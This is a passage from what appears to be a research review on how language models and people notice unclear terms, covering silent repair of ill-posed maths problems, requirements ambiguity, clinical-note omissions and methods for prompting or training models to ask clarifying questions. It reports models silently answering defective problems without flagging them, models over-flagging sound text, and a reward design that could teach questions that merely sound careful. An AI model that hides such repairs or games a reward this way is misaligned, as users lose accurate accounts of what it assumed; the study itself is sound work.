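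Nine models checked this problem. Eight listed defects and asked for clarification, as models usually do when someone asks them to look for defects. The ninth, a leading model at its highest reasoning setting, declared the problem well posed and answered it. Rivin takes this as a sign that more reasoning makes models more likely to repair problems silently. Kirichenko and colleagues' larger comparison also found that reasoning training reduced abstention, but one model's response to one problem adds very little to that evidence.

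The ninth model may even have had a good reason to answer. On the most natural reading, the pairs form a space of dimension rℓ. Each pair picks out the ℓ points where its map fails, counting repeated points, and the possible sets of ℓ points form a space of dimension ℓ. Fixing the points therefore leaves

rℓ − ℓ = (r − 1)ℓ

dimensions, whatever the genus. The choice of definition could still matter, but the missing genus does not on this reading. The essay doesn't report the ninth model's answer, so it's unclear whether the model missed the ambiguity or judged it harmless.

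The largest body of evidence is an audit of nearly 200 problems from a commercial benchmark, all written and reviewed by mathematicians. A checker model flagged more than half as not well posed. It rated about a third of the flagged problems impossible to answer because something was missing, and about half substantially ambiguous. The model that had solved the problems never asked for clarification.

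No second mathematician has confirmed the flags yet, and no one has measured the false-alarm rate. A checker that rejected sound text as often as GPT-5.2 did in the ISO experiment would flag more than half of a benchmark that had no defects. The claims about missing symbols deserve more weight than the overall count because they should be easy to confirm by reading the problems.

Rivin also noticed that models refused less often when they had to fill in a form with a field for the final answer, even though the field accepted any text. Benchmarks and business software often use such forms. If the effect holds up, the answer format causes some silent resolution, and changing the format could reduce it without retraining the model.

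### Contested terms in institutions

Unlike a missing symbol, which has an intended value that the author could supply, a term such as "hate speech" often has no single intended meaning, because people disagree about what it should cover. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that a model which settles the meaning of such a term for an institution takes over a decision that people should be able to see and dispute.

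Suppose a social network uses a model to remove hate speech. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite studies in which different models applied incompatible definitions of the term, so the network chooses a definition when it chooses a model, perhaps without anyone discussing it. A user whose post is removed doesn't see which definition was applied. The model gives even borderline posts one of two labels, and staff no longer have the arguments about them that would show the policy needs revising. If researchers later use the labels as data, they also adopt the model's definition.

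Human moderators also have to decide what the term means. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that a model applies its reading on a far larger scale, that people tend to treat its output as final, and that institutions usually have named decision-makers and ways to appeal. The last point depends more on the institution than on the model, since a network can publish its definition and hear appeals whether people or a model apply the labels. Human moderators working through thousands of posts have little time to deliberate. Even with a published definition, someone would have to decide borderline cases, as in any system.

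Gur-Arieh and colleagues make the more unusual claim that agreement between models would not solve the problem. They discuss a study in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles to the same scenarios and, in 85% of them, disagreed about what counts as humanity's benefit. That study treated the disagreement as a fault to reduce. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the principle leaves a real moral choice open, which agreement between models would hide. Their argument is persuasive for terms like "humanity's benefit", but it is conceptual, and they do not measure how often institutions lose anything of value.

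In 2024, US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a dispute over whether a contractor's insurance covered installing an in-ground trampoline. He reasoned that models can show how people ordinarily use a word because they learn from so much everyday writing.

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 invented insurance disputes that about 1,300 people had already judged. They asked each model whether the insurance covered the loss, wording the question nine different ways. The model gave the same verdict under every wording in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

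The best model, GPT-4, was less erratic than that figure suggests. It gave the same verdict under at least seven wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Some wordings, such as asking whether one disagrees that someone is *not* covered, were also hard for people. But several smaller models were useless even with the plainest wording, and three of them gave the same verdict in every dispute.

GPT-4 came closest to human opinion. Its probabilities accounted for 60% of the variation in how many people thought the loss was covered. With a cut-off tuned to the human answers, they also predicted the majority's verdict 83% of the time, while always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time. GPT-4's probabilities contained some information about how divided people were, but a judge who reads only the model's "yes" or "no" would not see it.

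In one dispute, an insurance policy covered damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". An artist had filled a bathtub with paint, which leaked and damaged the walls. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The prompt asked it to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source", which may have led it to overlook the more obvious problem that paint is not water.

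The experiment can't show whether the models would have mentioned such problems in a written answer. People could choose "can't decide", but the models had to pick a side. The test included only one large commercial model, GPT-4, which is several generations old.

Newer models may give more consistent answers, but consistency alone would not make those answers suitable for a court. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein distinguish between whether a method gives repeatable results and whether it measures the right thing. In their example, a careful survey that asks breakfast cereal buyers how hot the sun's surface is could give the same result every time without revealing anything about the sun. Likewise, if a model always gave the same meaning for "landscaping", a judge would still need separate evidence that ordinary speakers use the word that way. If they use it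 in several ways, the judge would have to choose between them and explain the choice.

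## How human readers handle unclear terms

People also settle on one meaning of an unclear term without noticing that there is another. Software engineers have described this happening in their own projects, and psychologists can make it happen with a trick question.

### What writers leave out

A document that explained every word would be unreadable. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy argued in 1982 that speakers design what they say for a particular audience. Speakers rely on common ground, the knowledge that both sides have and believe they share. A nurse can write "attendance" in a report to the clinic's manager without defining it if both have always used it to mean the number of visits. The word becomes unclear when the report reaches someone who doesn't know this, such as a new employee or a language model.

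Clinicians leave a lot out of their notes. Fox and colleagues found 1,030 discrepancies between 53 of the notes they audited and the recorded consultations, and 574 of these were missing facts. Some of the omissions were faults, but a concise note can properly omit details that its readers don't need.

Readers assume that the writer makes sense. The philosopher Paul Grice described a norm of cooperation in conversation, under which someone who hears a question expects it to have an answer. This assumption usually serves people well, but it gives them little reason to look for a second meaning once they have found one that works.

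### Subconscious disambiguation

*Ambiguity in Natural Language Requirements Documents* (Berry, 2007) uses "subconscious disambiguation" to mean understanding an ambiguous phrase in one way without being aware of any other. The idea comes from Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg. In their example, a client wants to protect a small group of people from "the hostile elements of their environment". The client pictures an igloo, but the analyst immediately thinks of a space station.

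Small words such as "only" can cause the same trouble. Berry gives the sentence "The spam filter only marks the e-mail it considers to be spam." It could mean that the filter marks spam without deleting it, that it marks nothing except spam, or both. All three are sensible for a spam filter, so a programmer's general knowledge would not settle which one the client wants.

*Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) discusses a more dangerous case. Software had to shut off a tank's pumps if the water "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". The water level varied continually, so the engineers needed a way to summarise four seconds of readings. They used the minimum without noticing the alternatives. The standard choice in many other branches of engineering is the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared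 value.

Suppose that waves move the level smoothly between 99 and 103 metres once a second.

| How the software summarises four seconds | Result | Shuts off the pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 101.00 m | Yes |
| Median | 101.00 m | Yes |
| Root mean square | 101.01 m | Yes |
| Minimum | 99.00 m | No |

If the minimum water level is used, the pumps keep running however high the water rises, as long as a wave briefly brings the level down to 100 metres at least once every four seconds. The engineers' reading is arguably the literal one, because water that dips to 99 metres has not remained above 100. But it was a poor guide to safety, and asking about waves would have exposed the problem.

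Kamsties and colleagues also measured how many ambiguities students at two German universities found. Teams of three reviewers spent a total of 4.5 hours on a document. They found 18% of its ambiguities with a general checklist and 25% with a checklist for the type of system. When students translated the requirements into a formal specification language, they noticed only 9%, although they interpreted 72% correctly. If both percentages refer to the same set of ambiguities, the students misread between 19% and 28% of them without noticing.

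According to Kamsties and colleagues, simply asking reviewers whether a requirement is ambiguous doesn't help much, because the reviewers are unaware of the other readings. Many language models, however, tend to report ambiguity in clear text too when asked that question.

### The Moses illusion

Most people answer "two" when asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", although many of them know that the ark was Noah's. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, describe the original experiment by Erickson and Mattson. Participants went along with the wrong name in 52.3% of their answers to four such questions, even though they knew the right one and had been warned that some questions might be unanswerable. The wrong name has to be similar to the right one. The effect disappeared when the question named Nixon instead of Moses.

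Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong name or term. They told the students that some questions might be unanswerable and that the correct response to those was "can't say".

| Response | Sound questions | Distorted questions |
|---|---|---|
| The answer that fits the sound version | 76% | 49% |
| Another answer | 6% | 3% |
| "Can't say" | 11% | 39% |
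| "Don't know" | 7% | 9% |

The students flagged 39% of the distorted questions and 11% of the sound ones, a d′ of about 1.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning both had a higher d′ on swapped words in the ISO experiment, but they objected to far more of the sound text. The comparison is rough because the students were answering trivia questions rather than judging definitions, and some lacked the relevant knowledge. When 120 people from the same student population had to supply the correct names and terms, they succeeded 70% of the time.

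People might notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit tested this explanation by telling some participants to take questions literally and others to ignore small errors. If people normally notice the error and then overlook it, taking the question literally should be easier, because it saves them a step. But participants told to ignore errors answered faster and made fewer mistakes. Speckmann and Unkelbach's results also count against this explanation, since participants could always answer "can't say". In later experiments, the researchers paid people for correct answers and charged them for wrong ones, and the illusion shrank only slightly.

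These results suggest that people usually don't notice the wrong name, rather than noticing it and saying nothing. The leading explanation is that they compare only part of a question with what they remember and stop when the match is close enough. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes this as settling for a "good enough" representation of the sentence. People also tend to accept "More people have been to Russia than I have" as a normal sentence, then struggle to say what it means.

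The account resembles how GPT-5.2 silently repaired the definition of standby redundancy, but the causes may differ. Nobody trained the students to predict the next word or rewarded them for pleasing a rater, so a reader can acquire the habit of silent repair without either kind of training.

### Asking questions while building

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) compared people and models in 100 conversations from a building game. One player, the architect, could see a target structure but not build it, so the other, the builder, had to follow the architect's instructions. The conversations contained 182 clarification questions, 218 requests for confirmation, and 40 ambiguous references of the kinds the study examined, such as an unclear "this" or "that".

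The builders asked many questions about the task, such as whether they were about to repeat the same pattern, but they almost never asked about the ambiguous references. Madge and colleagues found only one such reference that was even close to the subject of a later clarification question.

Many of the ambiguous references needed no clarifying question. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes no difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole structure. Other references caused extra work. When one architect referred to "the previous one", the builder chose the wrong meaning and had to redo the step. Given the same conversation, a model asked which of two placements the architect meant. Another builder, told to make "the same thing on the other side", later made extensive revisions, while a model asked how to mirror the blocks.

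The models sometimes asked useful questions that people did not, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis would predict. But the models saw selected moments from the conversations, and no architect answered their questions, so the study doesn't show that asking would have saved time. Instead of asking first, the human builders could also easily place a few blocks, ask "like that?" and let the architect correct them. A reviewer who returns written comments on a report can't check this way.

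### Omissions in messages to patients

Reviewing is closer to what physicians did in a study by Biro and colleagues, who planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors. Fox and colleagues cite the study as a human comparison for their model judges, which were much better at detecting added or altered facts than omissions.

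Fox and colleagues conclude that the imbalance appears to be characteristic of machine judges. They call the comparison indicative only, because the physicians reviewed a different kind of document and the study gave none of its own notes to human reviewers. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-written clinical notes, reports that omissions may be especially hard for people to spot too. Even if the physicians' results do carry over, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds.

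### Human and model referees

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers submitted to AI conferences, then sorted the criticisms from the models and from the papers' human referees by topic. Nearly all the models devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than the human referees did. The gap was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 20 for GPT-5 mini. The prompt asked the models to assess clarity, so a missing instruction does not explain the gap.

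However, a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer comments, because the models also wrote longer reviews. If a person makes four criticisms and a model makes ten, and each makes one about clarity, the shares are 25% and 10%, a gap of 15 points. Several models also criticised reproducibility more than people did, by up to 13 points. Some of those criticisms may be about unclear terms, since a complaint that a paper never defines "convergence" could count as either clarity or reproducibility.

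Models also seem to praise clarity less than people do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) examined reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference, about a fifth of which were almost entirely AI-generated. Human reviewers named clarity as a strength in 17% of their reviews. AI-generated reviews were 32% less likely to do so, which implies a rate of about 12%. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports a similar difference in comments on strengths, except for OpenAI's models, which emphasised clarity about as much as people did. These results suggest that many models give clarity less weight in both praise and criticism. If they were simply lenient about unclear writing, they should praise clarity more often than people do.

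*Beyond Imitation* suggests that busy referees often avoid checking technical details thoroughly, so more of their comments are general or about clarity. People's emphasis on clarity therefore may not reflect more careful reading. Models also comment on clarity. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), poor writing and technical clarity formed one of 14 groups of recurring criticisms.

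Agreement on ratings is weaker evidence about unclear terms, because a model can give a paper a sensible rating and still miss an undefined term that makes one of the paper's claims impossible to check. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with experts paid by The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research in economics and social science. GPT-5 Pro's rankings of 57 papers by overall quality agreed with the experts' rankings at least as well as the experts' rankings agreed with one another. But the models varied in how many of the experts' specific concerns they identified.

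All these comparisons depend on what referees chose to mention. A better test of detection would give people and models the same papers with unclear terms planted in them, along with unaltered copies to measure false alarms.

### Whether a team exposes an unclear term

A team of people may be better than a group of models at noticing unclear terms, because people with different backgrounds may interpret a term differently and discover the ambiguity when they disagree. Kamsties and colleagues describe comparing several people's interpretations as the most effective way to find ambiguities, although it is practical only for small sets of requirements.

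A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose a term has two readings, a fraction q of people adopt the less common one, and n people interpret the term independently. The chance that both readings appear is

P(both readings appear) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

If 30% of readers take "attendance" to mean visits, a group of three will include both interpretations 63% of the time. If only 5% do, a group of three will include both 14% of the time, and a group of ten 40%. If everyone on a team has learned the same interpretation, adding members doesn't help. The readers also have to compare their interpretations, since two people can understand a word differently for months without finding out.

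*The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents* (Ribeiro, 2016) provides the most direct evidence against the idea that people notice unclear terms better than language models do. Ribeiro searched 277 pages of requirements from three projects for ambiguities that people tend to overlook, such as an unclear "this" or a plural subject, and found 18. Ribeiro then interviewed the chief requirements engineers about four of those most likely to cause damage. The engineers had not noticed any of the four. They said that everyone on their teams had interpreted each one the same way, even a "this" with five possible meanings, and that none had caused a problem.

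These interviews are weak evidence about the rest of the team. An engineer who had not noticed an ambiguity may not know how colleagues read it, and Ribeiro did not ask the colleagues separately. In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) nevertheless conclude that a serious requirements process is enough to bring everyone to the same reading. Four ambiguities are little evidence for that conclusion, and the study had no projects without such a process for comparison.

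The evidence that models share errors, such as the overlap between DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6-astra on missing definitions, doesn't settle the matter either, because nobody has measured how much people's errors overlap on the same questions. The Moses illusion shows that many people can make the same mistake. But about half of the answers in Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment avoided it, so comparing several people's answers would often have revealed the faulty question.

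Ribeiro attributes the teams' shared readings to continual discussion and knowledge of the business, which probably tend to lead them to the meaning the client intended. Two models that both give "Trademarks" its usual meaning have no such knowledge of the contract, so their agreement is poor evidence that they are right. But the knowledge that helps a team choose the right meaning can also keep its members from noticing the ambiguity. The teams had missed the 18 ambiguities in several inspections, and a researcher found them by searching for words on a list.

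## Trials of remedies

The simplest remedy for a language model is for the user to tell it what kind of problem to look for, an approach similar to Ribeiro's word list. Other remedies change the steps of the review, give the model information it lacks, or change its training.

### Asking for unclear terms

A user can ask a model to point out any problems in a report or to list every unclear term. No one appears to have compared these two requests on the same documents, but separate experiments suggest that the general request misses a lot and the direct one flags too much. Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve automatic reviewers on a general task, and the reviews barely changed when the researchers broke a paper's argument. When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether a programming task was ambiguous, Claude 3.5 answered yes for nearly every task, whether it was ambiguous or clear.

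*Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested a more direct prompt by giving Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, the same questions with and without instructions about ambiguity. On questions whose answers can depend on location, the instructions raised the model's score on the ambiguous ones from 0 to 32 out of 100 but cut its score on the clear ones from 30 to 7. The harm evidently depends on the kind of text, since on a set of trivia questions the ambiguous score rose from 0 to 77 and the clear score hardly changed.

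A more detailed prompt can also reduce the number of false alarms while making each flag less trustworthy. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 raised 131 flags on clean copies of 15 machine-learning papers, and a panel judged 12 of them clearly false. With a structured prompt it raised 69 flags, 9 of them clearly false, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. An author might still prefer the shorter list. Because the copies were clean, these counts don't show whether the structured prompt missed more real errors. The kind of complaint mattered more than the prompt. For the leading systems combined, the panel rejected 67% of the flags about mathematics on these papers and 3% of the general ones.

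A prompt that lists kinds of unclear wording should probably include unclear scope. Su and Cardie sorted the reasons models gave when they correctly called a question ambiguous. The models said more often than people did that two things shared a name, and less often that the scope was open, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" The answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle. Nobody has tested whether naming scope in the prompt corrects this imbalance.

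### How many flags an editor has to check

Even a fairly accurate reviewer produces mostly wrong flags when few terms are unclear. Suppose a document has 100 terms and 5 are unclear. A reviewer with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-alarm rate will correctly flag 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 terms on average and wrongly flag 0.1 × 95 = 9.5. In general, if a fraction u of the terms are unclear, D is the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

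share of flags that are right = uD / (uD + (1 − u)F)

This gives 27% here. For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 3.7%.

The formula also shows why a precision figure from a balanced test can mislead. On one dataset, the vagueness detector in *ClarifySTL* found 92% of the vague requirements, and 90% of its flags were right. Its accuracy implies that about half of the requirements in the dataset were vague and that it wrongly flagged about 10% of the rest. The table applies the detector's rates, and Claude 3.5's rates on programming tasks with ambiguous words, to the document with 100 terms.

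| Reviewer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 70% | 10% | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Rates of the ClarifySTL detector | 92% | 10% | 4.6 | 9 |
| Rates of Claude 3.5, asked directly | 97% | 94% | 4.9 | 89 |

The ClarifySTL detector's precision would fall from 90% to about a third. An editor could still check 14 flags in a few minutes, and might find that worthwhile for a contract or a safety requirement, but 94 would be too many to check.

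### Listing the facts and checking each one

The most successful trial of a restructured review comes from Fox and colleagues, who replaced the question "Is anything missing from this note?" with a series of questions about single facts. Their pipeline has four steps:

1. A model reads the transcript of the consultation and lists the medically important facts, about 39 on average. It does not see the note, so the note can't influence the list.
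2. A second pass removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model checks the note for each fact in turn and records whether the fact is fully present, partly present or absent. It takes a second look at the facts it judged absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The second method does the listing and checking in a single call. It uses the prompt from the earlier optimisation search, this time with enough room for the model to reason. The model scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

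| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

The best of the eight ordinary judges flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a d′ of about 0.1. Both new methods reach about 1.2, so they seem equally good at telling the notes apart, with the single call flagging more readily. The comparison is rough because the false-alarm rates rest on only 3 and 7 false alarms out of 112 notes. The pipeline cost about 45 cents a note and the single call about 5 cents, but the pipeline names the omission, and a doctor can act on "the note omits the clindamycin allergy" much faster than on the single call's score of 9.

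The last step of the pipeline affects how many omissions it catches. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The gap is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the total. On a smaller set of notes, the rule about critical facts flagged 20.6% of those with an omission, while a cut-off on the share of listed facts, set to give the same false-alarm rate, flagged 7.6%.

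Fox and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from having a list. When they gave an ordinary judge the pipeline's list but asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. The list accounts for about a third of the gain and the separate verdicts for the rest. A user who asks a model to "list the key terms and then comment on the report" may get only the gain from the list.

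Neither method reliably detects when the writer has removed a fact from its proper place but restated it under another heading. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 such notes, and the single call flagged 4. The pipeline also detects added or altered facts poorly, since an invented detail doesn't remove anything from the list. A clinic would also need an ordinary judge.

The pipeline may have done well because Fox and colleagues built the benchmark in the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. They reply that a separate recipe with different prompts ranked pairs of notes about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which judgment came from which, and agreed with the pipeline every time. However, the physician is one of the paper's authors, and ten notes is a small sample.

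Results were less clear on real notes. Among the commercial scribes' notes, the pipeline flagged 51.7% of those with a verified omission and 22.4% of those a panel had cleared. The single call flagged 85.1% of the notes with omissions and 44.2% of the cleared ones. More is missing from real notes than from the carefully repaired ones, so the old cut-offs no longer worked. With a new cut-off, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the cleared ones. Anyone adopting the method would have to set the cut-off on their own documents, which requires notes that someone has already checked.

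### An untested version for terms

To adapt the same idea to unclear terms, the reviewer lists the terms that the argument depends on, writes the plausible readings of each, checks whether the text shows which one is meant, and flags a term only if the choice of reading changes the conclusion. The table applies this to the clinic paragraph from the beginning.

| Term | Plausible readings | Does the text decide? | Does the conclusion change? | Flag |
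|---|---|---|---|---|
| "missing" | Failing to reach; longing for | Yes, the first | | No |
| "evening" | After 5 p.m.; after 6 p.m. | No | No | No |
| "attendance" | Visits; different people | No | Yes | Yes |
| "rose" | Since the months before; since the same months last year | No | Yes, if attendance varies by season | Yes |

The last row shows a possible advantage of the procedure, because a reader who notices the problem with "attendance" may stop looking for others. The step about the conclusion should also remove many needless flags.

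This extends the clinical method, and no one appears to have tested it in full. Its weakest step is listing a term's possible readings. A model that has never seen Exhibit A cannot list the narrow meaning of "Trademarks", so it would pass the term as clear. The step about the conclusion could also fail, because a model that excuses a flawed definition might excuse an ambiguity in the same way. Each additional check also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a reviewer checks 40 sound terms and has an independent 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one wrong flag is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

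The nearest trial is *A Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Detecting and Resolving Pragmatic Ambiguities*, in which Nair and Anish reviewed the requirements for two transport systems. A model listed the ambiguous terms in each requirement and wrote a question about each. For example, an administrator might expect "real-time analytics" to update every minute, an engineer every millisecond and a manager every day. The system searched the rest of the document for an answer. If it found none, it compared passages from three Wikipedia collections of increasing size, which stood in for readers with different amounts of knowledge. It then flagged the requirement if the passages differed too much.

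On the second document, GPT-4o mini's average scores imply that it flagged roughly two-thirds of the ambiguous requirements and 15% of the clear ones. At those rates, it would flag about 3 terms correctly and 14 wrongly in the document with 100 terms. Nair and Anish did not compare the system with a plain request to find ambiguities, so the trial doesn't show that the extra steps helped.

The system had no step for checking whether an ambiguity mattered, and some of its errors show why one might be useful. It flagged "cached" in a requirement that users be able to access data as soon as the system has cached it, an ambiguity Nair and Anish considered trivial. Its suggested rewrites could also be worse than the original ambiguity, because they could replace a visible gap with a specific error. When a requirement called for a traffic system to calculate unspecified "measures of effectiveness",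 one rewrite specified measures of daylight in buildings.

### Comparing several readings

A reviewer can also look for disagreement between independent readings of the same text. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each dialysis requirement into logic five times, and a solver looked for specific cases where the translations disagreed. For a requirement that fluid temperature be between 33 and 40 °C, the solver found that some translations allowed exactly 33 and 40 °C and others didn't. The model then used such cases to rewrite the 12 flagged requirements until five new translations of each agreed.

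Agreement shows that the model now interprets the requirement in one way. The manufacturer may have intended a different meaning, so the system gives the rewritten text to the user for approval. The study also didn't check whether people would call the 12 flagged requirements ambiguous, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

The concrete cases may be the most useful part. In another test, the model answered questions about what the dialysis machine must do and could revise its wrong answers after feedback. In the end, 80.0% of its answers were correct when the feedback named the requirement it had broken, and 98.5% were correct when the feedback also described a situation in which its answer failed. A human writer might also find "What happens at exactly 200 mL/min?" easier to act on than "This range is ambiguous", though the study didn't test this.

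Repeated readings help only if the less likely reading sometimes appears. If a model assigns 98% probability to one reading, five independent attempts will include the other only about 10% of the time. The split may be even more uneven for words with local definitions. More attempts, or a second model, would have failed to reveal many of the stable and shared errors that Wu and Xiao found.

An older method used differences between readings to decide when a clarifying question was worth the user's time. Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, simulated several conversations in which a user answered a clarifying question, then measured how widely the users' intended meanings varied. With pᵢ as the share of users who intend meaning i, the measure is the entropy

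H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If 70% of writers use "attendance" for people and 30% use it for visits, the entropy of its meaning (H) is 0.61. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but if only 1% of speakers mean that, H is 0.06 and asking which Boston they mean would usually waste time. When a system could ask about only a tenth of the examples, asking about those with the highest H improved its results twice as much as choosing at random.

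Answers to clarifying questions don't help every model, however. On sentences with two possible French translations, a chat version of Llama 2 13B preferred the intended translation 50% of the time without help and 41% of the time after reading a clarifying question and its answer. GPT-3 improved from 50% to 86%.

### Supplying definitions and checking first

When a definition exists, giving it to the model is more reliable than asking the model to detect that it is missing. Source definitions fixed most of the errors on Wu and Xiao's made-up vocabulary, while definitions the model wrote itself fixed almost none overall. Attaching the glossary or the definitions clause is therefore better than relying on a search to find it. Wu and Xiao also tried a decoding method that makes a model rely more heavily on the passages it receives. It lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on 1,200 contract questions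 by 2.8 points, perhaps because many of those passages lacked the definition.

If a definition isn't written down anywhere, the system has to get it from the user. Rivin's tool Polya, described in *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, does this separately from solving the problem. A user pastes in a mathematics problem, and a validator checks whether it is complete. If a symbol is undefined, the tool displays a question about it in plain English, then produces a corrected problem for another model to solve. One mode runs three validators and combines their findings.

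The separation makes sense because models often find defects when they have no other task, but the evidence for Polya is limited. Rivin writes that most exchanges need only one or two turns. Without a false-alarm rate, it is unclear how many problems without defects the tool would delay with needless questions.

*In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2025) describes a legal drafting trial in which GPT-4o was given a list of what each document should contain. Lauritsen and Westermann wrote 15 incomplete or faulty drafts, five each of a tenant's letter, a sale contract and an employment contract. One draft said only that the writer was selling a car to Reed Thomas, who would collect it on a given date. GPT-4o asked which car it was, what it cost, who was selling it and whether the seller would be liable for defects.

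| Document | Questions covered everything missing | Final text met the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a landlord | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sale contract | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Employment contract | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The list of requirements probably explains much of this success, because the model could check each draft for every item on it. A manager's report rarely comes with such a list. The model also asked for details outside the list, such as how the tenant had contacted the landlord, although the prompt told it not to. Every draft had a flaw, so the trial doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have left a complete draft alone. The employment contracts show that good questions don't guarantee a good document. None of the final texts contained invented facts.

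### Training models to ask

Prompts and checklists depend on someone remembering to use them. Training could make flagging a habit, and Kim and colleagues tried an early version of this in four stages. They first collected the questions that a model handled badly. The model then rewrote each question with more detail, and they measured how much more predictable the new wording was to it:

information gain = average entropy of the question − average entropy of the rewrite

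Here entropy measures the model's uncertainty about each next word. A large gain suggested that the model could interpret the question in several ways and had chosen one, so Kim and colleagues treated the question as ambiguous for that model. In the third stage, the model wrote a request for clarification. In the fourth, the researchers trained it on these requests and an equal number of questions it already handled correctly.

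The table gives scores out of 100 for Llama 2 7B on two sets of questions that differed from its training data.

| Method | Training examples | Place questions, clear | Place questions, ambiguous | Trivia, clear | Trivia, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0 | 30.4 | 0 | 47.7 | 0 |
| Prompt about ambiguity | 0 | 7.3 | 32.4 | 27.2 | 68.1 |
| Training on all human labels | 10,036 | 37.7 | 41.5 | 58.1 | 71.3 |
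| Training on the model's own ambiguities | 3,088 | 41.0 | 43.1 | 59.3 | 75.7 |

Training improved both scores at once, which the prompt did not do on either set. Some of the gain on clear questions probably came from practice answering short factual questions. Another version of the model learned to reply with stock requests for clarification and scored about as well, so the results don't show that training taught the model to identify the unclear words.

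Kim and colleagues used the model's own sense of ambiguity because a model that knows of only one "national championship" has no basis for asking which one the user means. For reviewing, the drawback is that this training would give the model no examples of flagging a word whose local definition it hasn't seen. The model knows of only one meaning for such a word too, and it is especially likely to assume that meaning without saying so.

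More recent methods use reinforcement learning to reward useful questions, and they differ mainly in how they judge usefulness. Zhang, Knox and Choi's earlier method scored a question by how the conversation turned out. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses an LLM judge to rate the question, which is flexible but could teach a model to ask questions that merely sound careful. *Clarify or Answer* (2026), which deals with questions about images, uses fixed rules. A question passes if it asks about something specific, such as which type or version the user means, and fails if it is only "tell me more". The rules also check for keywords linked to each kind of ambiguity, which a model could learn to include without asking anything helpful.

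*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures the effect of the question on the answer. Its reward compares how probable the correct answer is with and without the clarifying exchange:

reward = ln P(correct answer | with the exchange) − ln P(correct answer | without it)

The reward is 0.64 if the exchange raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.95, and 0 if the question changes nothing. A separate model with fixed weights calculates the probabilities, so the standard stays the same as the trained model changes. The trained model also gets a bonus for asking when the request is ambiguous. The method needs a known correct answer for every training example, which is easy to supply for trivia but much harder for a review of a manager's report.

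*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) reports the clearest results, from training a model to work out what an unclear phrase in a conversation refers to. Before training, the model asked a question in 52% of the clear cases and only 26% of the ambiguous ones, which is worse than asking at random. It was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.2% for a version that never asked. After training on worked examples, it asked in every ambiguous case and in no clear one.

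Reinforcement learning added little to this. The best method reached an average reward of 0.940, against 0.938 for training on the examples alone, and the others did worse. Cases that needed several questions were the hardest. The model trained on examples alone asked the right number in 89% of the cases that needed two questions and 67% of those that needed three, and one reinforcement method lowered these figures to 65% and 34%. Clear and ambiguous cases were separated perfectly, which suggests that the test closely resembled the training examples, whereas a reviewer would have to recognise unclear terms in documents quite unlike those it was trained on.

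### Developers' guidelines

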